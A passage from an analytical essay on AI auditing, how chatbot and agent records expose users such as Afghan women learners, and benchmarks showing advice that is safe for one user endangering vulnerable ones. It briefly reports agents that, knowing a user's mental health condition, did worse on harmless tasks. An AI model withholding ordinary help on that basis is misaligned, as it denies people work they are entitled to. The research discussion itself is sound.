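Defenders of auditing can reply that auditors are free to choose other criteria. Birhane and colleagues' definition doesn't limit an audit to software or error rates. They describe "ecosystem" audits, which examine both a system and the people and institutions around it. In one, researchers held workshops about child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. In a sociotechnical audit of this kind, auditors could ask who might see a user's chats and what would happen next. Internal auditors could do the same, since Raji and colleagues' framework already includes a social impact assessment.

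Auditors could easily test for some of the dangers that the Afghan women described, and the results would be as easy to check as an impact ratio. They could hand the learner's unlocked phone to a second person and see whether that person can find yesterday's chat. They could also tell the tutor that the user is a woman in Kabul, ask it 100 times where to study, and count how often it recommends a public place.

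Audits can therefore cover exposure in principle, but few are that broad in practice. Only 15 of the 337 abstracts that Birhane and colleagues analysed came from ecosystem audits. These audits also tend to be less precise, and a vague finding gives a company less to act on. An auditor who reports that a tutor "raises concerns about local safety" will probably achieve less than one who reports that it recommended an internet café in 40 of 100 tests.

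Writing precise criteria requires help from someone who knows the danger. Jin and colleagues recommend that the writers of a standard consult people other than its users, such as defence lawyers in the case of DNA software. For the AI tutor, this would mean consulting learners, who may put themselves at risk by taking part. Asking teachers and organisations that already work with the learners might be safer, but they would know less about each household. Auditors would also have to collect evidence without creating records that could endanger the people they consulted.

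The wording of the requirement would matter as much as its subject. If a standard required companies to "consider exposure", a company could comply by adding a paragraph to its report, much as the laboratories could comply by discussing a wrong estimate without measuring its effect on accuracy. A rule that other people who pick up the phone must not be able to open old chats would give the auditor a test that the tutor could fail.

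## How does an AI system expose a person to harm?

Suppose a learner uses a shared phone to ask a chatbot for a plan to learn Python in three months, and mentions that she can study only while her brother is at work. The exchange, or some sign of it, can then exist in seven places, so deleting the chat from the phone the next day may remove only one copy.

| Where the trace is | What it reveals | Who could see it, and how |
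|---|---|---|
| The screen | The words as she reads them | A relative who looks over her shoulder |
| The phone | The app, saved chats, browser history | A relative or thief who can unlock it; police or an opponent in a lawsuit who obtain a search |
| The account | The same chats on every device where she is logged in | Anyone with her password; an employer that manages the account |
| The network | Usually that she contacted a chatbot, and when | The owner of the Wi-Fi, the internet provider, a state that monitors them |
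| The provider's servers | The full text and her account details | The company's staff; courts and police, through legal demands |
| The assistant's memory | Facts it stored from earlier chats | Anyone who opens a new chat in her account |
| Connected services | Emails, calendar entries, receipts | Whoever shares the inbox, the calendar or the bank card |

The network usually exposes the least. Encryption hides a user's words from the internet provider, but not the fact that their phone contacted a chatbot at two in the morning. Encryption cannot hide those words from the company that runs the chatbot, because the company has to process a question to answer it. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* contrasts chatbots with Signal, a messaging service that delivers messages it cannot read.

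OpenAI and Anthropic say they usually remove a deleted chat from their servers within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer if it has banned the account or the law requires it. Some assistants also store facts about a user separately, so the learner might delete the Python plan but leave behind a note of her brother's working hours.

### Searches of phones and laptops

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, The Washington Post, 2026) describes 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, found through a search of US public records and local news. In many of them, the chats came from the person's own device.

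In September 2025, police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 parked cars, and he let them search his phone. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT whether there was any way they could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. In a Michigan lawsuit, a tyre salesman's lawyer offered a complete search of his client's devices. The salesman's former employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and the judge awarded the employer some of its legal fees.

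American courts have so far given such chats no special protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, asked Claude about defence strategies, and prosecutors obtained the chats from his devices under a search warrant. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to treat them as confidential communications with a lawyer. One reason, according to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), was that AI tools do not hold law licences.

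The traces had consequences for these men, but the courts had good reason to want the evidence. The case of a teenager known as R.K.C. is more troubling. He sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, arguing that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. He then lost his privacy when defence lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT on the public record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark. His own lawyer said the logs had no bearing on how the case ended.

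Twelve cases is a minimum, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain. Court records also rarely capture what happens inside a family. *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You*, by the US divorce firm Weinberger Law Group, explains that a spouse must go through the legal process to get someone's chats, but a relative who knows the passcode can read them without doing so.

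### What the provider keeps

A company may also have to keep conversations a user has deleted because of a lawsuit she isn't involved in. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations even after users had deleted them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions but not Enterprise and Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI still held some data from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could open.

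The plaintiffs in the same lawsuit also gained access to older chats. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI had sampled them from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards that satisfied the court: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the rest. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

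None of these accounts identifies a user whom the orders harmed. They do show that a company can promise deletion in good faith and then have to break the promise, which a learner could not have known when she pressed the button.

Police can also request user data from OpenAI. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The figures below come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

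| Period | Requests for chats and other content | Requests for names, payments and other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests for content grew about elevenfold in 18 months, but they remain few for a product with so many users. The numbers don't show whether the people concerned had done anything wrong. The figures for late 2025 also exclude US national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 for that period).

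Sometimes OpenAI contacts the authorities itself. Its software flags conversations for human reviewers, who report a user if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck, a man in Florida spent months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him in May 2026, which may have saved her life. OpenAI has also faced criticism for not reporting conversations to the Canadian authorities when it banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in British Columbia.

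Users know little about who else reads their chats. Two OpenAI users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Links that strangers could find

Many people have published their chats by accident. When a user shares a conversation, the chatbot creates a web address for it, and search engines may list that address. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok. Some contained medical questions, and at least one contained a password. Grok's share button carried no warning that the chat could become public.

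ChatGPT warned users, and they had to opt in. Nolan reported that Google still indexed over 4,500 shared chats. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* put the number at about 100,000, which OpenAI did not dispute. OpenAI removed the feature, but the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, had saved many shared chats. The Washington Post's *How People Really Use ChatGPT, According to 47,000 Conversations Shared Online* (2025) drew on those copies.

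The problem remained in July 2026. *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (Axios, 2026) reports that a reporter could find business plans and a clinical trial planning document among files that people had made with Claude. Anthropic replied that nobody can guess the links to these files, and that search engines find a link only after someone posts it somewhere they can access. That may well be what happened, but a learner who sends a link to a classmate can't control where the classmate posts it.

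These reports prove exposure on a large scale, but they don't show how many people then lost a job, a relationship or their safety. Forbes traced two of the Grok users, and neither had known that their chats were public.

### Text that names nobody

Removing a name from a chat does not make its author anonymous. In an invented example, a city has 500,000 young women, and one chat reveals that its author is learning to program, that her brother works nights at a bakery, and that she used to attend a particular school. If one young woman in 100 is learning to program, one in 100 has such a brother and one in 50 went to that school, and these facts are unrelated, the details together fit about one person:

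500,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1

A neighbour who read the chat could recognise her. A stranger would need other records to compare it with, but a language model can extract identifying details from a huge number of chats far faster than a person could. The model may also pick out the wrong woman, who would then face suspicion over a chat she did not write. For these reasons, National Law Review warns companies that removing identifying details reduces the risk but does not guarantee anonymity.

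Even trivial text can identify a person if someone holds a record linking the two. In 2025, US investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and quoted some prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the investigators used this information to demand the user's other conversations, name, addresses and payment data from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* cites Forbes, which described the demand as the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for user data.

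That warrant concerned one suspect, but a "reverse prompt warrant" would make a company search everyone's chats for particular words. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, asked whether judges would approve one. American judges have often approved similar warrants for search engines. In a country that bans women's schooling, the police could use such a search to find anyone who had asked for a study plan. This harm is still hypothetical, and Stanford CIS did not know how well OpenAI could carry out such a search. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* calls it an open question whether the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state, protects conversations with a chatbot.

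### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the rising water, the exposure is the people and houses in its path, and the vulnerability is whatever makes the damage worse, such as mud walls or a lack of savings. For the learner, the hazard is a brother prepared to punish her for studying. The developer has most control over her exposure, which is the set of traces of her studying that her brother can reach. Her vulnerability depends on what she would lose if he found them, and it is greater if she has no other phone and nowhere else to live.

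The analogy with flooding fails because people behave differently from water. A brother who finds one suspicious message may start checking the phone every night, so exposure can increase the hazard. Unlike a river, he is responsible for what he does. A flood also has to reach a house while people live there to harm them, but a record can survive for years until someone dangerous acquires it.

### Two hundred sessions

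A small risk grows with repetition. If *p* is the chance that someone discovers a given session, the learner stays safe only if she gets through every one of her *n* sessions undiscovered. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each session carries a 0.5% chance of harm, the chance of harm at least once over 200 sessions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a design change reduced the chance per session to 0.05%, the total would fall to about 10%. To keep the total below 1%, the chance per session would have to be about one in 20,000. These percentages are illustrative.

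The formula assumes that sessions are independent and all carry the same risk, but real households differ. Suppose half of all learners have relatives who never look, while the other half face a 1% chance of discovery per session. The average is still 0.5%, but over 200 sessions the first group faces no risk and the second faces a risk of about 87%. Overall, about 43% of learners would be discovered, fewer than the formula predicts. However, a company that looked only at the average would underestimate the danger to the second group.

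Saved histories also violate the assumption. If the phone keeps every chat, a relative who looks once, on the last day, can find all 200 sessions. The student's risk then depends less on how often she studies than on whether anyone ever opens the history.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan

Government registers can expose people in the same way as saved chats, because a later ruler may inherit them. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they gained control of systems that held Afghans' fingerprints, iris scans, addresses and relatives' names. Foreign governments and institutions had paid for many of these systems and helped build some. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of the systems. One of them, a US Defense Department system, contained records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Its handheld scanners could each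 store several thousand profiles, and military officials told The Intercept that the Taliban had seized some of the scanners.

A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban tried to use such equipment. They detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises and told him they would kill him if they could confirm that he had been in the military. They found no match and let him go.

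It is less clear whether the Taliban found anyone through the records. A judge fled before Taliban members reached her home. They then went to her mother's house, whose address she believed was only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. It is reasonable to infer that they got the address from that system, but a neighbour could also have told them. Human Rights Watch concluded that the Taliban may have used the data in some cases. A former government adviser said ministry staff lost access to the army and police payroll system a week before Kabul fell and believed the US had removed its servers. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* also treats the extent of Taliban access as unresolved.

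In 2016 and 2017, local journalists reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, identified members of the security forces with biometric scanners and executed them. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* adds that nobody knows where the fighters got the data. For a separate data breach that affected Afghans with ties to foreign forces, *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites 210 house searches, 99 people who received direct death threats, and an anonymous caseworker's list of 200 people allegedly killed after the breach. These figures do not establish that the leaked data led the Taliban to each person.

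Some Afghans had expected the danger and protected themselves by making the register less accurate. Five judges told Human Rights Watch that they had concealed their profession when they registered for the national identity card, and a deputy commander had listed himself as a farmer.

### Rohingya refugees' data

Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, members of a minority persecuted in Myanmar, faced a similar danger. From 2018, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them and issued the "Smart Cards" they needed to receive aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

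Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees. All but one said they had thought the registration was only for aid and a headcount. One man saw on his receipt, which was in English, that an official had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar, though the official had not asked him. UNHCR denied any wrongdoing and said it had explained the purposes, obtained consent and put no Rohingya at risk.

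Of those interviewed, 21 learned that their names were on lists of people Myanmar had verified for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Leaving their shelters out of fear was already a harm, although no one in the camps had been forcibly returned when Human Rights Watch published its findings. Their fear was reasonable, since Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back in the 1970s and 1990s. Whether such exposure alone would entitle anyone to compensation is a separate legal question.

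Myanmar has continued to use the lists. By April 2025 it had confirmed 180,000 refugees as eligible to return, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingya refugees eligible for return, says Bangladesh* (2025). By 31 July 2026 it had verified 308,797 of 828,824 names as former residents, according to the Singapore outlet Tabla. Bernama's *Myanmar Confirms Nearly 309,000 Rohingya Eligible For Return Once Rakhine Security Improves* (2026) gives 308,975. Myanmar also says that 4,241 people on the list were involved in terrorist activities. Refugees who registered to get food may therefore now be suspected of terrorism by the government that drove the Rohingya out.

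### Assistants that can act

A chatbot mostly records what a user types. A personal agent, an AI assistant that carries out tasks, also creates records with other companies. Suppose the learner asks one to buy a programming book and enrol her in an online course. The shop has a record of her order, the bank has a record of the payment, and the courier has her address. Her inbox contains a receipt, and her calendar shows the class times. Her father could notice the payment on a bank statement without touching her phone. Deleting the chat would not remove any of these records.

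An agent can also leave personal data behind when it fails at a task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed these dangers. In one example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. If the user withdraws permission halfway through a task, other agents may continue it, and companies may already have stored the data.

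An agent can also infer facts that the user never stated. Someone who often asks the agent to read messages aloud may have poor eyesight, and a schedule of pet-care deliveries can reveal when a home is empty. Jenkins and colleagues offer these as plausible scenarios, but they did not measure how often such guesses are right.

Access to an agent is also more dangerous than access to a chat history. A brother who opens a saved chat can read what his sister asked. If he finds an agent still connected to her email, he can ask it who else is in her class.

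## Why is the same answer safe for one person and dangerous for another?

A chatbot's answer can hurt the person who asked for it even if nobody else reads it. Suppose two people ask how to lose weight without a gym, and the chatbot advises both to eat a little less, weigh themselves once or twice a week and measure their waist every fortnight. An overweight office worker can follow this advice safely, but a 17-year-old who has recently regained her weight after anorexia may relapse if she follows it, because tracking her body and restricting food are part of the illness. The harm is context-specific because it depends on who reads the advice.

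The 17-year-old is an invented user from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025). The next two cases in the table below come from real ChatGPT conversations analysed in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The last is a scenario from *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026).

| Advice | Someone it suits | Someone it endangers |
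|---|---|---|
| Eat less and weigh yourself every week | An overweight adult | A girl recovering from anorexia |
| Do heavy strength exercises | A healthy adult | A user in India who has had surgery on the small intestine |
| Try to grow closer to a relative | Someone who has lost touch with the relative | A user in Brazil whom the relative abused in childhood |
| Tell the authorities about a suspicious device | A teenager who can trust the police | A teenager in North Korea |

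Context-specific harm includes boundary harm, such as the danger to an Afghan learner who follows advice to study in an internet café. It also includes harm from activities that nobody forbids, such as lifting weights after surgery.

### Scoring an answer with and without the user's profile

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. They used a language model to turn Reddit posts into general questions about health and money, and selected 48. The questions covered topics such as debt, savings, diet and drinking, and contained no personal details. They put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025.

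People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 characteristics, such as income, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards. It used these ratings to derive an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). If harm was probable and serious, for example, the score had to be 1 or 2. The model scored the answers once for a generic user and once for each client.

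| Model and topic | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

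For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Scores depended much more on the client's vulnerability than on the model. For the same topic and level of vulnerability, the three models' scores were never much more than half a point apart, but each model scored at least 2.3 points lower for highly vulnerable clients than for the least vulnerable.

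### Can an AI judge be trusted?

The judge is the weakest part of this experiment. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions by reading its reasoning, but did not compare its scores with those of doctors or financial advisers. The instructions allowed it to deduct a point for highly vulnerable clients and add one for clients with strong resources. This rule could explain the entire rise in scores for the least vulnerable clients and about half of the fall for the most vulnerable.

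One of the two cases the researchers describe in detail also seems less dangerous than its score suggests. A delivery driver with two children earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot advises him to put it in a savings account while he thinks, and then to pay off expensive debt. The researchers call the savings account financially damaging because it would earn about 4%, while his cards charge over 20%. But on $3,500, a difference of 16 percentage points costs him about $47 a month, so a short delay would do little harm. The anorexia case is stronger because the only warning about eating disorders comes at the end, after detailed instructions for cutting calories.

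The study has other limits. Its clients were invented, with only three for each topic and level of vulnerability, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. Ingmar Weber co-wrote both this study and the Afghan one, so they are not independent support for the view that safety depends on a user's circumstances.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who did not write either study, applied nearly the same scoring to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something lasting about their health or life in an earlier chat. They used a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score these conversations with and without that background.

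Giving the judge the user's background raised the share of conversations rated unsafe (a score of 3 or lower) from 29.3% to 44.9%. About one in four conversations that had seemed acceptable were now rated unsafe for the person asking, while far fewer moved in the other direction. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because exercises that suit most people can injure someone with a particular condition.

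Their judge could also adjust a score by a point for vulnerability. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, to which the adjustment does not apply, also got worse in all four countries. The adjustment alone therefore does not explain the result, but a judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may still look harder for danger. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated unsafe without the background, and found a specific fault in every one. In one, ChatGPT had advised against testing a baby for tuberculosis who had been exposed to it. The researchers did not check the scores with the background in this way, and they do not know whether any user suffered harm.

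Both studies give good reason to think that testing with a generic user misses dangers to vulnerable people, but their evidence of how much it misses is weaker.

### Do newer models do better?

The donated conversations did not become steadily safer with newer models. When the judge rated them without the users' backgrounds, the share rated unsafe rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. In India, for example, it went from 10.9% to 28.9%. People may have asked harder questions as they grew used to ChatGPT, but the share also rose, from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1, among 240 users who took health questions to both models. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though there were few conversations with that model.

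Iranmanesh and colleagues tested newer models on 400 messages from fictional people whose options are limited by law, poverty or other people. They based the situations on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups, but the messages never mention these limits. One message is from a child in Pakistan who works at a brick kiln because of a debt his family inherited. Models advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

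An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer or better advice. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 on most measures:

| What the judge scored | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the person's situation | 3.72 | 4.41 |
| Giving advice the person can act on | 2.75 | 4.17 |
| Using a suitable tone | 3.71 | 4.76 |
| Avoiding physical harm | 2.73 | 3.48 |
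| Avoiding social harm | 2.45 | 2.68 |

Results improved least on social harm, which means punishment by a person's family, employer or community. Many of the Afghan learners feared this kind of harm. Claude models followed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 gave advice that was easier to act on than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but no safer. A sympathetic tone is therefore a poor guide to whether advice is safe to follow.

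The judge knew facts about each person that the models had to infer, which may seem unfair. But people who knew the regions correctly recognised the situation in 189 of a sample of 200 messages, so a provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could have understood them. The judge's scores also agreed well with those of people from the regions on a subset of the answers. However, all the messages were in English, and real users might reveal more or less than the fictional ones.

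Good average scores can hide answers that are dangerous for some people. *HelpBench* (2026) tests advice on digital privacy, safety and security, which people may need because someone is watching them. Models averaged 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%.

### People with several disadvantages

Researchers have begun to build tests for particular groups. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested 18 models against standards that depend on the user, and concluded that the models failed to act safely. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 types of risk for older people who use chatbots, and *CASTLE* (2026) tests safety for students. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that psychologically vulnerable users of role-play companions had more volatile emotions during use than healthy users.

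A person can belong to several such groups, and two disadvantages together can be worse than their sum. Suppose a chatbot advises people with an infected cut to wait two days before seeing a doctor. In this invented example, the advice leads to serious illness in:

- 1% of healthy people who live near a clinic
- 2% of people with diabetes who live near a clinic
- 2% of healthy people who live six hours from a clinic
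- 10% of people with diabetes who live six hours from a clinic

Diabetes and distance each add one percentage point to the baseline risk of 1%, so if their effects simply added up, the last figure would be 3%. The other 7 points come from the combination. A tester who examined diabetes and distance separately would find only the one-point increases.

Existing tests rarely isolate the effects of particular combinations of problems. The highly vulnerable clients in *Safe for Whom?* have several problems at once, but they also differ from the other clients in many ways, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which combination caused the harm. Iranmanesh and colleagues label each scenario with one main barrier even if several apply. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) goes further by combining personal characteristics, such as disability or substance use, with settings such as emergencies.

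Nobody can test every combination of characteristics. If each of the 14 characteristics in *Safe for Whom?* had only two values, there would be 16,384 different clients to test for every question. Testers have to choose which combinations to test, and people who live with these disadvantages are likely to know which ones matter.

### The risk of telling a chatbot more

Users could make advice safer by describing their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by adding one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question. They started with either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference, because the two groups chose mostly the same facts.

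Disclosing five facts raised the average score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4. No amount of disclosure in the experiment fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the full profile, but five facts narrowed it from 2.2 points to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4's health advice and from 1.9 to 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's financial advice. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect minimal, which seems too harsh for finance, where five facts closed about half of the gap or more with every model.

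Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, found a larger benefit. They gave six older models up to ten facts about the user in 14,000 scenarios, and the average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. One of their three criteria was how well an answer fitted the user, so a model that knew nothing about the user was bound to score worse. They also built a system that asks for the most useful facts before it answers. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety scores by up to 31.6%, compared with 43.2% when the models had all the facts. A few well-chosen questions can therefore provide much of the benefit while users disclose less.

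For an Afghan learner, however, telling the tutor even one fact about herself may be too risky. The tutor could advise her more safely if it knew that her brother must not find out she is studying. But if she typed this and he opened the chat, he would learn both that she was studying and that she was hiding it from him. Someone with credit card debt usually takes a much smaller risk by typing their income.

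The amount of disclosure that is safe differs between people. In an invented example, describing her situation reduces the learner's chance of being hurt by bad advice over a year from 4% to 1%. But the chats now reveal more, so her chance of being punished over a discovered chat rises from 2% to 7%. If the two harms are equally bad and rarely happen together, her total risk rises from about 6% to about 8%. A woman in the same city with a private phone might face no extra risk of discovery, so her total would fall to about 3%.

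Automatic profiles would save users from repeating themselves, but they depend on stored information. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety system that builds a profile from the user's chat history and uses it to decide whether to allow, modify or refuse each request. If a learner deletes her chats to protect herself, the system would have little history to build a profile from. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that such profiles could enable surveillance and suggest, among other options, keeping them on the user's device. That would keep the profile from the company, but on a shared phone her brother might be able to read it.

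Disclosure can also fail to make the advice safer. In the unsafe conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already told ChatGPT what it needed to know. ChatGPT used the information to adapt its tone and content but did not add warnings or refer the user to a doctor. Such a provider is in a weak position before any forum, because it cannot claim that it lacked the information, and its users exposed personal details without getting safer advice in return.

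In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents that knew about a user's mental health condition generally completed fewer harmful tasks, but they often did worse on harmless ones. A user who discloses such a condition may therefore get less help with ordinary work. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), remembered personal details can also lead an assistant to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

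Information a user shares to get help can also reach the wrong people. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. The software connects the remark with recent messages about deadlines and late nights, classifies it as a crisis and triggers a formal report. This could happen without any part of the software malfunctioning.

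Sometimes a chatbot can avoid the problem by covering several situations in one answer. A tutoring chatbot could suggest an internet café to learners who can go there safely and downloaded lessons to everyone else, without asking who the learner is. This would not work as well for the girl recovering from anorexia, because she would still see the instructions for cutting calories. The chatbot would do better to ask her about eating disorders before giving any numbers.

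### Does fitting advice to local restrictions help enforce them?

A critic might object that a tutor that never suggests that a woman in Afghanistan leave the house helps enforce the Taliban's restrictions. It would also withhold useful options from women whose families would let them go out. A learner who never hears about scholarships abroad may not realise that she could apply for one. Developers who don't know these families would have to guess at local rules, and might assume the strictest ones to be safe.

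The objection is a good reason not to withhold information, but it does not count against warnings. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that a stateless person may risk detention by contacting the police. A chatbot that mentions this risk does not endorse the detention. Their argument draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the rights people have on paper and what they can actually do. Advice that ignores this difference does not make anyone freer, and the person who follows it bears the risk.

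The women in the Afghan study wanted help getting around their restrictions. They asked for a tutor that respected "the boundaries that are non-negotiable", but they also wanted English alongside their own language so that they would not lose opportunities for remote work.

Behmanush and colleagues are less clear about who should set the limits. In their discussion they call for "user-steerable boundaries", but in their conclusion they recommend restricting a tutor's output to non-negotiable social boundaries, without saying who decides what those boundaries are. Leaving the choice to the user is easier to defend. A learner could tell the tutor to leave out activities outside the home, and change the setting when her situation changed. The developer would provide the option and explain the dangers, but wouldn't decide which rules she has to obey.

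User control also has weaknesses. A setting that hides outdoor activities is another trace someone could find, and a father who controls the phone could choose the strictest option for his daughter. User control works better for limits that other people impose than for dangers that come from the user's own condition. The learner knows which rules her family enforces, but a girl with anorexia might use the settings to turn off warnings about dieting. The developer still has to choose a default, which determines what advice a learner gets if she never opens the settings.

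## Can exposure be reduced without destroying the evidence that redress needs?

A learner who deletes every chat with an AI tutor is safer from her brother, but if the tutor's advice gets her hurt, she can no longer show anyone what it told her. Auditors cannot check the deleted chats either. Behmanush and colleagues recommend "exposure control", which includes anonymous access, minimal history and rapid deletion. A critic could object that these features also protect the provider, because users cannot prove their complaints without a record.

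### The records that accountability creates

People who want accountable AI usually ask for more records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers of AI agents to log what an agent receives, which tools it uses, what it produces and how it reasons, including the plans it rejects. It also recommends an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. If an agent enrolled a learner in the wrong course, the log would help her prove it, but her brother could also learn about the course by opening the interface on her phone.

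Protecting a log against tampering can make exposure worse. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes an agent that sends an email for a customer. The company copies the address, subject line and text into a log so that an auditor can check the email months later. The log's entries are mathematically linked, so deleting one breaks the chain, which makes the sensitive data hard to remove. Encryption only partly solves this, because the company under audit may hold the key.

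*Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, examines such side effects. It builds on Agre's 1993 description of how firms rearrange work so that computers can track it. "Accountability capture" refers to how organisations reorganise work and software to produce records for accountability, and to the effects that follow. For example, an employer that must be able to justify dismissals may record when staff swipe their badges at the office door. Some staff then swipe in and leave again, so the employer starts recording how long they stay.

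Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It records information about the system's users | 41% |
| It records information about other people affected by the outcomes | 9% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
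| Possible re-use of the data is a concern for its record-keeping | 18% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade the recording | 23% |

Few of these organisations seem worried about the re-use of records, although nearly half use them to monitor staff. Records that expose people can still mislead an auditor. One respondent described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. But 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive.

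The survey relied on a paid online panel, and most respondents had no more than five years of experience. It measured what respondents said their employers record, but not whether those records harmed anyone. The 18% could reflect carelessness or good safeguards.

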